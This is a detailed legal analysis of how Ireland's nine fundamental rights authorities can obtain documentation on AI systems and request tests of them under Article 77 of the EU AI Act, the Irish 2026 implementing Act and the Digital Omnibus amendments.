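# Ireland's fundamental rights authorities under Article 77 of the EU AI Act

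## The nine authorities and which of them has a given case

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. It covers companies and public bodies inside and outside the EU once a system is on the EU market or people in the EU use its output. Article 77 gives additional powers to public bodies that already protect fundamental rights. These bodies can obtain documents about certain AI systems and, if the documents are not enough, ask a regulator to have the system tested. Ireland has named nine such fundamental rights authorities. They include the Data Protection Commission, which can fine multinationals, and an ombudsman who hears complaints from soldiers.

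*Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a briefing for members of the Irish parliament (Lynch and Davis, 2026), describes how the Act sorts AI systems by risk. The Act bans a few practices outright, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. It leaves most systems, such as spam filters, largely alone, and its main rule for chatbots is that people should know they are dealing with a machine. It imposes heavy duties for high-risk AI systems, which pose serious risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Before such a system reaches the market, its provider must assess the risks, govern the data, write technical documentation and make human oversight possible. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work, such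 as an employer or a government department.

A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, or because of what people use it for. Annex III of the Act lists the uses: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services and benefits, policing, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and elections. For example, software that ranks documents is high-risk if it ranks job applications, but may carry no duties if it ranks invoices. According to Mondaq's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a system in a listed field may escape the high-risk label if its provider can show that it poses no significant danger to people's health, safety or rights. The provider makes that judgement first, so a rights body's case may depend on how a company has classified its own product.

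Two kinds of public body oversee AI systems, and they check different things. Market surveillance authorities check whether systems comply with the AI Act and can order their correction or withdrawal, or start the process that leads to a fine. Ireland divided this work among its existing sector regulators, with a new body, Oifig IS na hÉireann (the AI Office of Ireland), to coordinate them. The AI Office of Ireland is separate from the European AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Act's term "competent authority" covers both the market surveillance authorities and the bodies that supervise product certifiers.

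A person rejected by a hiring tool wants to know whether someone discriminated against her, and may care little whether the provider's paperwork is in order. Her question falls under equality law, which other bodies have administered for decades. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler (2025) explain in their legal commentary, *Article 77. Powers of authorities protecting fundamental rights*, that the AI Act is not meant to disturb that division of labour. Article 77 therefore leaves the rights bodies' roles unchanged and improves their access to evidence. They need this access because a system can comply with every requirement of the AI Act and still endanger people's rights, a situation covered by Article 82.

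### How Ireland arrived at nine

The AI Act's first task for national governments was to name the rights bodies by 2 November 2024. In May of that year, the Irish government opened a consultation on implementing the Act. In July, the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) argued in its *Submission to the Public Consultation on National Implementation of EU Harmonised Rules* (2024) that, as the country's national human rights institution and equality body, it was "by definition" an Article 77 body.

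Dara Calleary, then a minister of state, published the list on 31 October 2024, two days before the deadline. The Department of Enterprise's notice, *Minister Calleary announces key milestone in the implementation of the EU regulation*, said that being listed would not make the nine bodies competent authorities for the AI Act or give them new tasks or obligations. They would get extra powers to help them do their existing jobs. The notice did not explain why each body was chosen, but it described fundamental rights as including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection, following the wording of the Act's first article. This partly explains why an electoral commission and an environmental regulator are on the list.

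The list had no basis in Irish statute for almost two years, until the Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (2026), the Irish parliament's national framework for applying the AI Act, became law on 21 July 2026. Section 53 defines a "relevant fundamental rights public body" in words that follow Article 77, names the same nine bodies, and adds any other body that the Minister for Enterprise prescribes. According to the Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026 Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), the purpose is to integrate these bodies into the supervision of high-risk AI systems.

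Under the 2024 notice, the Minister could revise the list at any time. The Minister can now add a body by regulations, which either house of parliament can annul within 21 sitting days. Removing any of the nine, however, would require an amending Act.

### What each body can already do

Being listed does not give a body a new field of work. Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Austrian government's guidance on Article 77, says that a listed body can act only where it had a legal basis before the AI Act, so a consumer authority cannot use Article 77 to take up a labour dispute. In Ireland, those legal bases range from the Ombudsman Act 1980 to the Electoral Reform Act 2022, and the powers they give vary widely. No official document assigns Annex III uses to particular bodies, so every entry in the last column of the table is an inference from the body's mandate.

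| Authority | Mandate and founding law | Existing powers, in outline | Annex III use likely to reach it (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An Coimisiún Toghcháin (Electoral Commission) | Elections and referendums; Electoral Reform Act 2022 | Registers parties, reviews constituencies, informs voters, recommends; can issue notices against online electoral disinformation so far as those provisions are in force | Systems meant to influence how people vote |
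| Coimisiún na Meán (media regulator) | Broadcasting, video on demand and online safety; Broadcasting Act 2009, with later amendments | Investigates, orders, fines | Vote-influencing systems that operate through online platforms |
| Data Protection Commission | Personal data; Data Protection Act 2018 and EU data protection law | Inquires, orders, halts processing, fines | Remote biometric identification |
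| Environmental Protection Agency | Pollution, waste, drinking water quality; Environmental Protection Agency Act 1992 | Licenses, inspects, issues directions, prosecutes | Safety components in water supply |
| Financial Services and Pensions Ombudsman | Customers' complaints against financial firms and pension schemes; an Act of 2017 | Mediates and investigates; issues binding decisions, including compensation | Credit scoring; pricing of life and health insurance |
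| Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) | Human rights and equality; an Act of 2014 | Reviews law, recommends, holds inquiries, gives legal assistance, appears in court as a friend of the court | Recruitment screening |
| Ombudsman | Complaints about public services; Ombudsman Act 1980 | Examines complaints, obtains files, recommends; cannot bind | Decisions on eligibility for public benefits |
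| Ombudsman for Children | Children's rights, and complaints about public bodies and schools; an Act of 2002 | Investigates, recommends, advises ministers; cannot bind | School admissions and the marking of exams |
| Ombudsman for the Defence Forces | Complaints by serving and former members; an Act of 2004 | Investigates, recommends to the Minister for Defence; cannot bind | Selection and promotion of personnel |

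Access to documents is therefore more useful to some of the nine than to others. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a data protection authority can already obtain any information it needs for its tasks, and Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler point out that the EU's Court of Justice has confirmed that these powers are wide. They contrast this with equality bodies, for which the EU's older equality directives specify no investigatory powers. Irish law goes further than those directives and lets IHREC hold inquiries, but most of its daily work consists of recommendations, legal help and court interventions. A provider's technical file could give it evidence for this work that it would otherwise struggle to get.

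Of the nine authorities, the Ombudsman for the Defence Forces has the weakest case for inclusion, because the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A tool that ranks officers for promotion looks like ordinary personnel software, and Annex III covers promotion decisions. But a provider or the Department of Defence could argue that a system built only for an army is a military one. If that argument succeeded, this ombudsman would have few systems left to ask about.

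Which body takes a case depends on the bodies' mandates, because neither Article 77 nor section 53 contains a rule for deciding. The Ombudsman and the Financial Services and Pensions Ombudsman have jurisdiction based on who the deployer is. For the Ombudsman for the Defence Forces, and largely for the Ombudsman for Children, jurisdiction depends on who is complaining. For the Data Protection Commission and IHREC, it depends on the right at stake, whoever the parties are.

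If a bank's scoring system refuses a woman a loan and she suspects that her nationality counted against her, she can complain to the Financial Services and Pensions Ombudsman about the bank's conduct. The Data Protection Commission can examine what the bank did with her data, and IHREC can help her bring a discrimination claim. The Ombudsman cannot help her, because a bank is not a public body. If the deployer is instead the Department of Social Protection and the decision concerns a disability payment, she can complain to the Ombudsman but not to the Financial Services and Pensions Ombudsman. The Data Protection Commission and IHREC have the same roles as before. If the payment is for a child, the Ombudsman for Children may also have an interest.

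So most serious cases could go to any of two or three authorities. In its 2024 submission, IHREC warned of gaps in accountability if several bodies held the role without a clear division of tasks. In its *Observations on the draft revised Interpretative Note* (2025), a letter to the Department of Enterprise, it added that several bodies might send the same request, or each might wait for another to act. It proposed a single national gateway for Article 77 notifications, with a process for passing information to every body concerned. Section 53 provides neither. Until the nine authorities agree on an arrangement among themselves, a complainant would do well to write to more than one of them.

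### The argument over who qualifies

Article 77 gives powers to bodies that supervise or enforce "obligations under Union law protecting fundamental rights". Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler rightly call this wording ambiguous and set out two readings.

On the narrow reading, "Union law" means that EU law itself must provide for the body. The best support for this reading is a phrase that the Council, where national governments sit, added during the negotiations, "including the right to non-discrimination". Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler suggest that the Council singled out this right to make sure equality bodies were included. EU directives require these bodies, but they lack strong powers of investigation. If the drafters had that sort of body in mind, institutions based on national law alone would not qualify.

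The broad reading starts from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which, like directives, creates obligations to protect fundamental rights. Any public body responsible for protecting a Charter right should therefore qualify, even if no EU law requires that body to exist. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler give the example of national consumer authorities, since Article 38 of the Charter concerns consumer protection. They rightly think this reading better fits the AI Act's stated aim of a high level of protection for Charter rights. But the Charter binds member states only when they act within the scope of EU law, so a body that enforces purely domestic rules cannot rely on it for everything it does.

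On the narrow reading, three of Ireland's nine authorities clearly qualify. EU law requires a data protection authority, an equality body and a media regulator, and Ireland has given those roles to the Data Protection Commission, IHREC and Coimisiún na Meán. Two more are arguable. The Environmental Protection Agency enforces a good deal of EU law, but pollution limits are hard to describe as law that protects a fundamental right, and lawyers usually treat the Charter's article on the environment as a principle for policymakers. The Financial Services and Pensions Ombudsman provides the kind of out-of-court redress that EU financial law expects, but under an Irish scheme with a wider purpose. The other four (the Electoral Commission and the ombudsmen for public services, for children and for the Defence Forces) owe their existence to Irish statute and would probably have to be removed from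 the list.

Ireland has in effect adopted the broad reading, under which all nine authorities can stay on the list. The Charter covers voting in European and municipal elections, the rights of the child, fair working conditions, consumer protection and the environment. The Ombudsman's link to the Charter is slightly less direct, because the right to good administration is addressed to the EU's own institutions, but the rights to social assistance and equal treatment will usually be enough.

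Official opinion has moved the same way. The European Commission issued an interpretative note in October 2024, weeks before the deadline (Bertuzzi, 2024, *European Commission clarifies fundamental rights supervisors' role under EU's AI Act*). A revised draft was circulating by December 2025. IHREC welcomed its broad interpretation of "Union law", which included national measures that implement EU legislation and recognised the role of the Charter. In its letter, IHREC recommended that the note name the GDPR, the EU directive on police use of personal data and equality law as examples. Austria's guidance goes further in one respect by requiring that a body's powers come from national legislation, which is nearly the opposite of the narrow reading.

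If the broad reading is correct, Ireland's list is weak because of what it omits. Austria counts consumer protection and the protection of employees among the fields that Article 77 covers. Ireland left out its consumer authority, the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission, which is the type of body that Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler use as their example. It also left out the Workplace Relations Commission, which decides discrimination claims at work, although that body has stronger powers as a market surveillance authority. The list includes the complaints body for the armed forces but not the one for the police, even though policing has its own heading in Annex III. The Minister could correct any of these omissions by regulations under section 53.

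The 2026 Act settles which authorities are on the list for dealings between Irish public bodies, but only the Court of Justice can finally decide what Article 77 means. A provider could still argue that the article gives no powers to, for example, the Ombudsman for the Defence Forces.

The number of authorities varies widely between member states. Homo Digitalis (2025), a Greek digital rights organisation, counted 210 authorities in 25 of the 27 member states on 2 May 2025, an average of 8.4, so Ireland's nine is close to the mean. In *Italy and Hungary fail to appoint fundamental rights bodies under AI Act*, Kroet (2025) reported 22 entries for Spain, 14 for Portugal, nine for Bulgaria, two for Slovakia and none for Italy or Hungary. Greece chose four, according to Homo Digitalis. These totals are a poor measure of protection, since four bodies with general mandates may cover more than a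 dozen specialists, and Kroet attributes much of the variation to how national laws divide the work among watchdogs. The differences do support Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler's concern that governments would interpret the same sentence differently. The lists can also change. Spain has already revised the one it notified on 31 October 2024, as AESIA's *Authorities Protecting Fundamental Rights* records.

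### When the powers began

The powers in Article 77 began to apply on 2 August 2026, the date the Department of Enterprise had given when it published the list. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the EU regulation that amended the AI Act in July 2026, did not change that date. The legal alert *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that 2 August remained the starting date for every provision that the amendment had not postponed. The Omnibus did change how the authorities get the documents, which they now do through a market surveillance authority.

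The Department of Enterprise's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Commencement) Order 2026* (2026) brought the 2026 Act into operation on 31 July 2026, two days before the deadline, except for two paragraphs of a definition in section 78. That definition lists the regulators that can use the Act's new procedure for fines, and the two paragraphs name Coimisiún na Meán and the Data Protection Commission, which are also market surveillance authorities. The exception does not affect their status as fundamental rights authorities, because section 53 is fully in force. A companion order, the Department of Enterprise's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Establishment Day) Order 2026* (2026), set up Oifig IS na hÉireann on the same day.

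The Omnibus moved companies' obligations for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). In comments collected from member states by the Council of the EU (2026), the Irish government preferred extensions with fixed dates, for legal certainty. But Ireland's human rights commission, IHREC, had asked for no postponement and warned that high-risk AI systems would run for years without basic safeguards.

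Article 77 gives the nine authorities access to documentation created or maintained under the AI Act. For a high-risk AI system, that chiefly means the technical file and the logs, but providers of Annex III systems do not have to have either until December 2027. For the sixteen months before then, the authorities have a right to see documents that in many cases need not exist. During that period, an authority with strong powers of its own, such as the Data Protection Commission, will often do better to use those powers.

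Some high-risk systems will remain outside the high-risk duties after December 2027, because Article 111 of the AI Act has a grace period for systems already on the market. The Omnibus clarified the scope of that period, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Older systems come under the duties only once their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities have a separate deadline. A private employer in Ireland that bought a recruitment tool in 2025 could still be using it in the 2030s, and if the design stayed much the same, the tool's provider would never have to write the technical file that IHREC might want to read.

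## Getting the documents

The AI Act requires companies and public bodies to document high-risk AI systems, and Article 77 lets a fundamental rights authority read that documentation. For example, if IHREC suspects that a recruitment tool marks down women who have taken career breaks, it could get some of the evidence from the company that built the tool and most of the rest from the employer that uses it. An EU database may also contain a short entry about the tool.

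### What there is to ask for

The technical documentation is usually the most useful item. The provider must draw it up before selling the system and keep it for ten years. It covers how the provider built and trained the system, how well it works, and how accurate it is for particular groups of people, which IHREC would check first. Smaller companies may write a simplified version. In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), European Digital Rights (EDRi) and eight other campaign groups objected that the Digital Omnibus on AI had extended this option to firms with hundreds of employees, which can also build surveillance systems.

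Logs are the records an AI system automatically makes as it runs. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That is a short time for a complaints body, because by the time a job applicant has been rejected, complained to the employer and written to IHREC, the employer may have lawfully deleted the record of how the tool ranked her. A fundamental rights authority that expects to need logs should ask the market surveillance authority to act early, because section 70 of the 2026 Act allows market surveillance officers to secure records for later inspection.

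In a fundamental rights impact assessment, the deployer describes whom a system will affect and what could go wrong. The deployers who must write one are mainly public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and users of tools that score credit or price life or health insurance, so IHREC would not expect to find one at an ordinary private employer. The deployer reports the results to the market surveillance authority, which under section 60 must send a copy to the AI Office of Ireland.

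Deployers may now refer to their data protection impact assessment in their fundamental rights impact assessment instead of repeating it. EDRi fears that some will treat this as permission to skip the fundamental rights assessment. The change could also limit what authorities can obtain, because Article 77 covers only documents created or maintained under the AI Act, and the data protection assessment is a GDPR document. A deployer could hand over the fundamental rights assessment but decline to produce the data protection assessment it refers to. The Data Protection Commission could demand it anyway, but most of the other eight authorities would find that harder.

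Providers of Annex III systems and the public bodies that deploy them must make entries in an EU database, most of which is public. A rights body may first learn of a system from these entries. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler point out that providers must tell market surveillance authorities about problems, but not the rights bodies, and they doubt that the rights bodies will use their powers over systems they don't know about.

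The Commission wanted to abolish registration for systems in Annex III fields whose providers consider them not to be high-risk. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's institutions, opposed this in their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). They noted that, by the Commission's figures, the change would save 1,485 companies at most €148,500 a year in total. The EU's legislators kept the registration requirement but removed the provider's summary of its reasons and the list of countries where the system is on sale from the entry. IHREC will be able to see that a vendor claims an exemption for a CV-sorting tool, but not the reasons for the claim or whether the tool is on sale in Ireland. It must ask for the provider's written assessment to find out.

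### The old wording and the new

Under the 2024 wording, IHREC might not have been entitled to that assessment. The amended text, published in the EU's Official Journal in July 2026, changes almost every element of Article 77(1).

| Element | 2024 wording | Wording in force since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | High-risk AI systems in Annex III | No such limit |
| Material | "any documentation" created or maintained under the Act | "any information or documentation" created or maintained under the Act |
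| Whom to ask | Not specified; in practice the provider or deployer | The relevant market surveillance authority |
| Test | Access is necessary for the body's mandate, within its jurisdiction | The same |
| Form | "accessible language and format" | "accessible language and machine-readable format by electronic means" |
| Role of the market surveillance authority | The rights body informs it of the request | It must grant access, asking the provider or deployer for the material where necessary, without undue delay |
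| Rights bodies' existing powers | Protected by a recital | Protected by the article itself |

Article 77 is therefore no longer limited to the high-risk systems in Annex III. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler had criticised that limit as too narrow, and IHREC welcomed its removal while opposing much of the rest of the amendment. The main gain is that an authority can now ask for a provider's reasoning when the provider has decided that its system is not high-risk. Under the old text, the provider could reply that Article 77 did not apply, and the authority had no right to see the reasoning it would need to disagree. Authorities can also now ask about high-risk AI systems in regulated products such as toys and medical devices.

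The wider scope is less useful for other systems, because the Act requires few documents for them. Article 77 does not apply to AI that is high-risk because it is a safety component of a car, an aircraft or (since the Omnibus) a machine. The Act leaves those systems to the law on each product.

The new sentence is badly drafted. Read literally, "created or maintained from the relevant market surveillance authority" might cover only that authority's own files, but Article 77(1a) rules this out by requiring the authority to obtain material from the provider or deployer where necessary. The added word "information" does seem to cover the authority's own files as well, including complaints from the public and inspection notes. Those files may be the best source available until the companies' own documentation duties begin in December 2027.

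### Sending the request

The request goes to the regulator that supervises the system. That should be the Workplace Relations Commission for the recruitment tool and the Central Bank of Ireland for a bank's credit scoring. The Data Protection Commission and Coimisiún na Meán don't need to go through another regulator for the systems they supervise themselves.

Getting the documents is more complicated when one company makes both the tool and the general-purpose AI model it runs on. For most such systems, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, the amended Article 75 makes the European AI Office the provider's sole supervisor. An employer that only uses the tool stays under Irish supervision, so IHREC could get the employer's logs through the Workplace Relations Commission. But the technical file would be with the provider, which the Workplace Relations Commission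 does not supervise.

The amendment gives the European AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority but does not expressly place it under the Article 77(1a) duty to national rights bodies. The duty probably applies to the Office anyway, since it would otherwise have a large gap. However, another clause limits the use of information the Office collects with its new powers to the purposes of the AI Act, and a discrimination claim is arguably a different purpose. Many of the largest platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland, so Irish authorities may be among the first to face this problem.

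The request must also pass the test of necessity, which is harder to judge than jurisdiction. Jurisdiction is usually clear. For example, a pension fund's pricing model is outside the remit of the Ombudsman for Children. But the text does not settle who decides whether a request is necessary. The EDPB and EDPS asked the legislators to make the market surveillance authority only a point of contact, which would pass requests on without assessing their necessity or proportionality. The legislators did not adopt this proposal. Article 77(1a) requires access "subject to the conditions specified in this Article", which include necessity.

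That gives a regulator grounds to refuse a request that is plainly outside a body's field. The grounds should not extend much further, because the same article protects the rights bodies' independence, and they would have little of it if a product regulator could decide which documents a body needs for an equality investigation.

A request for documents does not need full reasons. Article 77(3) requires a "reasoned request" for testing, and the absence of that phrase from Article 77(1) looks deliberate. IHREC accepts that an authority should give minimal reasons, but argues that nobody should be able to refuse a request because it gives no more than that. A few sentences linking the system to the authority's mandate ought to be enough.

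The Commission has tried to address such questions in its interpretative note on Article 77, which does not bind the courts. A subgroup of the AI Board, where member states coordinate their work on the Act, was due to discuss the revised draft on 9 December 2025. According to IHREC, the draft supported broad access to documents but left out the right to receive them in accessible language and format. IHREC also wanted the note to rule out any requirement for extended reasons and to confirm that Article 77 let authorities go directly to companies. The Omnibus has since made that last request moot.

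IHREC had asked that authorities be able to choose between raw data and a version that a lawyer with no technical training could follow. The requirement of a machine-readable, electronic format gives them something close to raw data. It lets an analyst search a year of logs, which would be impossible with printouts, but it does not help a caseworker understand a table of error rates. The words "accessible language" should address that problem, but the article does not settle whether the provider or the regulator has to do the explaining.

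### The argument over a single channel

In its 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Commission called the amendments technical and explained the changes to Article 77 in one sentence. It carried out no impact assessment and expected no change in the AI Act's effect on fundamental rights. Recital 36 of the final text explains a little more, stating that the aim is to clarify and strengthen cooperation between the rights bodies and the market surveillance authorities.

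The EDPB and EDPS argued that a central point of contact would reduce the burden on companies. Otherwise, a vendor that sells across the EU could receive the same request many times. A regulator that already has the file does not need to contact the vendor.

IHREC saw the change as a loss of independence. It warned in December 2025 that market surveillance authorities would become gatekeepers, able to delay or refuse requests and filter the answers, and that the extra work would strain their capacity. The EDPB and EDPS liked the idea of a central contact but thought that making it the only route could be less efficient. EDRi and its allies still found the final text disappointing in June 2026, and expected the most friction where the police or migration authorities use the system.

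The legislators met some of these objections. The duty to act "without undue delay" responds to a request from the EDPB and EDPS, but the text sets no deadline in days and no procedure for a file held in another member state. The two bodies also asked for a clause protecting the existing powers of data protection authorities, and the final text protects those of every rights body. The legislators did not accept the objection to gatekeeping. An authority must still go through the regulator to get a company's documents, and nothing expressly stops the regulator from assessing whether access is necessary.

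A rights body may still use powers under its own statute to approach a company directly. Recital 36 confirms that the rights bodies keep any power they have "to directly request information from operators". The Data Protection Commission therefore keeps nearly all of its wide powers under the GDPR. The Ombudsman can still call for a department's files, and the Financial Services and Pensions Ombudsman can still investigate a bank.

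Usually, though, these statutes give an authority power over the deployer, because that is the organisation people complain about. The technical file is with the provider, which may be a software company in another country that has never dealt with the complainant. An authority can still ask the provider for the file, but Article 77 no longer obliges the provider to reply.

### An Irish Act written for the old text

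The Oireachtas based the 2026 Act on the 2024 wording of Article 77, which the amendment replaced less than a week after the Act became law. Section 59(1) still requires a rights body that makes a request under Article 77(1) to inform the market surveillance authority as soon as is reasonably practicable. This was useful when requests went to companies, but they now go to the authority itself, so the subsection is almost redundant. An official who reads only the Irish Act may write to the company first and wait for an answer that Article 77 does not require.

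Section 53 also still describes the rights bodies by reference to Annex III. A regulator should not rely on this to refuse a request about, for example, a medical device, because the EU regulation applies directly in Ireland and prevails over any conflicting national provision. Even so, both sections need a short amendment.

The Act provides the best argument for the new route. Under section 58, a market surveillance authority can seek a provider's documentation, its training, validation and testing data and, under stricter conditions, its source code. Anyone who does not give access commits an offence. Part 4, which contains the rules on rights bodies, has no matching offence for refusing one of them. If the 2024 wording had survived, IHREC could have asked a vendor for its technical file, and the vendor could have ignored the request without committing an offence under that Part.

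Section 58 may not cover a request that a regulator makes on a rights body's behalf, because it depends on the regulator's powers under Article 74(12), which extend only to what its tasks require. But Article 77(1a) has made obtaining these documents one of those tasks. Section 58 also names only providers. For deployers, the regulator can use section 70, which lets its officers require any person to produce records and makes it an offence not to comply without reasonable excuse. The general EU rules on market surveillance also apply to every operator of an AI system, including deployers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 74*. The AI Act also provides for fines for giving a competent authority incorrect or misleading information. Most of the nine rights bodies would lack this protection if they asked the company themselves.

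The amendment takes a direct right from IHREC and the ombudsmen, and in return gives them the help of a regulator that can compel an answer. For a body with weak powers, that is a reasonable exchange if the regulator is prompt and willing, but the Act offers little help if it is neither. Section 59(5) lets the Minister prescribe procedures for handling requests for tests, but not requests for documents. An authority whose request went unanswered would probably have to seek judicial review in the High Court.

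### Confidentiality, and the police and migration systems

A technical file usually contains trade secrets, which Article 78 protects along with source code, security interests and the conduct of investigations. Article 78 does not entitle a regulator to withhold the file from a rights body simply because the contents are confidential. Article 77(4) covers confidential material that rights bodies obtain and requires them to treat it in the same way.

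IHREC may read the file, but it cannot freely publish it or give a copy to the woman whose application failed. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler worry that this restriction will keep important information from civil society. In a discrimination case, her lawyers would probably have to seek the documents from the company through the court, though reading the file might help IHREC judge whether a case was worth supporting.

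Section 54 of the 2026 Act makes it an offence to breach Article 78 without reasonable excuse. The offence applies to market surveillance authorities, their staff and "any other person involved in the application" of the AI Act, which probably includes the staff of a rights body. Section 64 forbids the regulators' staff to disclose confidential information, but it exempts disclosures made in the course of their functions, so an officer who passes a file to IHREC under Article 77(1a) does not breach section 64.

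Stricter rules apply to AI systems used in policing, migration, asylum and border control. Providers and deployers register these systems in a closed section of the EU database, which the rights bodies cannot consult directly. IHREC has asked that market surveillance authorities give the rights bodies detailed summaries or redacted entries instead. If disclosing certain shared information would endanger public or national security, Article 78(3) requires prior consultation with the authority that supplied it and the police or migration body using the system. Exchanges between regulators also exclude "sensitive operational data", which the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines as data about preventing, detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings.

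Access then depends largely on who built the system. If An Garda Síochána, the Irish police, buys a face-matching tool from a vendor, the vendor has the technical file and the market surveillance authority can ask for it in the usual way. If the police develop the tool themselves, the file stays on their premises under Article 78(3), and only market surveillance authority staff with the right security clearance may read or copy it. The Act does not provide the same access for a rights body's staff, so IHREC may have to rely on what the market surveillance authority can tell it about systems the police build themselves.

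## Asking for a system to be tested

If the documents are not enough to establish whether someone has infringed EU law protecting fundamental rights, Article 77(3) lets a fundamental rights authority ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the high-risk AI system. The documents may be insufficient because a technical file contains the figures the provider chose to record, which may not include the one an equality investigation needs.

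The Digital Omnibus on AI rewrote the rules on documents but did not change Article 77(3), as the text published by the Council of the EU shows. The powers to request documents and to request a test therefore no longer cover the same systems, because a rights body can still ask for a test only if the system is high-risk. If a provider maintains that its CV-sorting tool is not high-risk, the regulator would have to settle the classification before anyone had a duty to test the tool.

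### When the documents are not enough

In a submission on the draft Irish Bill, the Ombudsman for Children's Office (OCO, 2026) called the two powers "sequential in nature". A rights body must request and read the documents before it can ask for a test. Neither the EU text nor the Irish one defines how large a gap in the documents must be to justify a test.

In its December 2025 letter on the draft interpretative note, IHREC proposed treating documents as insufficient if facts needed to assess an infringement were missing, unclear, inconsistent or in a form its staff could not use. Its examples include the origin of the training data, the results of monitoring after launch, and error rates broken down by protected characteristics such as ethnicity. Most of this follows from Article 77(3), because the criterion there is whether the documents allow a conclusion about an infringement. IHREC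 goes further than it needs to when it argues that inaccessible documents are insufficient "by definition". A regulator could reasonably offer to explain the file first, which would be quicker and cheaper than testing the system.

Many providers will have no technical file to hand over before December 2027, so it matters whether missing documents count as insufficient. A rights body that receives nothing knows less than one that receives half a file, so it would be odd if it had fewer options. A regulator might still object that the article applies only when there is something to read. The argument for counting missing documents as insufficient should also help if security rules prevent IHREC from reading the file on a face-matching tool that the police build themselves.

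### What the request must contain

Article 77(3) requires only that the request be "reasoned". Section 59(2) of the 2026 Act, as passed by the Oireachtas, adds two requirements. The request must state why the rights body thinks there "may be an infringement" of EU law protecting fundamental rights. It must also be sent to the market surveillance authority in the "prescribed form and manner", set by ministerial regulations.

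The first requirement should be easy to meet. A run of complaints from rejected applicants, together with a file that contains no breakdown by ethnicity, should be enough. The rights body cannot be expected to prove the infringement when it is requesting a test because it lacks that proof. A useful request would still go further than section 59 requires, by naming the legal obligation at stake, listing the documents received and what they leave out, and describing a test that would supply the missing information. If the regulator receives only a general suspicion, it will have to design the test alone and may choose an unsuitable one.

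The second requirement could cause trouble if the Minister has made no regulations, so an authority should check for them before it writes. Without them, a regulator might claim that it cannot accept a request because no form exists. That argument would be weak, because Article 77(3) grants the power directly and does not make it depend on a national form. If it did, an Irish minister could suspend an EU power by not making regulations. A reasoned letter should be enough. Section 4 allows documents that the Act requires someone to give to be delivered by hand or registered post, or by email if the recipient has agreed to it in writing. An authority can avoid a dispute about delivery by using one of these methods.

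Section 59(5) also lets the Minister prescribe how regulators handle and respond to these requests. OCO wanted mandatory guidelines, written in consultation with the rights bodies, because it feared that regulators in different sectors would apply the power inconsistently. The final text still uses "may", and the Minister has to consult only the minister responsible for the regulator concerned.

### Whether the regulator can refuse

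Under Article 77(3), the market surveillance authority "shall organise the testing". The Irish wording in section 59(3) is weaker because it requires the authority only to "consider" the request and tell the rights body what it proposes to do. Under section 59(4), if the authority proposes that testing is required, it must organise the test in accordance with Article 77(3) and provide the results. The Act does not specify what happens if the authority proposes something else.

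Read alone, the Irish text seems to let the regulator decide whether to test a system. "Consider" would be an odd word for a duty to comply, and subsection (4) applies only if the regulator has proposed a test, which implies that it sometimes won't. There are also practical reasons for giving the regulator this choice, since it might be able to get the missing figure from the provider within a week, or might have several requests and only one team to deal with them. Even the EU text's use of "reasoned" suggests that somebody will assess the reasons.

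But the EU text strongly suggests that a valid request obliges the regulator to organise a test. Under Article 77(3), the rights body "may" ask for a test and the regulator "shall" organise it. The legislators expressly allowed a refusal elsewhere. Under Article 75(2a), which the Omnibus added, a national regulator can ask the European AI Office to look into a system, and the Office can reply with its reasons for not acting. Article 77(3) contains no such option, and the legislators left it unchanged when they rewrote the paragraph on documents. The rights bodies' independence, which limits a regulator's grounds for refusing documents, also counts against letting the regulator choose whether to organise a test.

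An Irish court could probably reach that result without setting aside any of section 59. National courts must interpret domestic legislation in line with EU law as far as its wording allows, and section 59 leaves some room. To "consider" a request can mean checking that the body asked for the documents first, that it gave reasons and that the system is high-risk. The actions the regulator "proposes to take" can be its plan for the test. The Bill's purpose supports this reading: the explanatory memorandum from the Oireachtas describes it as giving "domestic legal effect" to the AI Act, and Lynch and Davis quote a government press release that called the Bill a "technical implementing measure".

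If a court found the Irish wording too clear to interpret in this way, the primacy of EU law would require it to apply Article 77(3) and disregard the conflicting part of section 59. Regulators have the same duty. In *Minister for Justice and Equality v Workplace Relations Commission* (2018), a case about the maximum age for police recruits, the Court of Justice held that the Workplace Relations Commission must be able to disapply Irish law that conflicts with EU equality law. The case concerned that body's work as a tribunal, but the duty also applies to administrative bodies. The Workplace Relations Commission now supervises recruitment tools, and would struggle to justify using section 59(3) to refuse IHREC a test.

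A regulator can still refuse a request that fails Article 77's conditions. It can also persuade the rights body to withdraw a request, for example if the provider has since produced the missing breakdown. Section 59(3) sets no deadline for the regulator's answer and does not expressly require the regulator to give reasons for a refusal. A rights body that disagreed with a refusal would have to go to the High Court, which could refer the question to the Court of Justice. A reference often takes more than a year.

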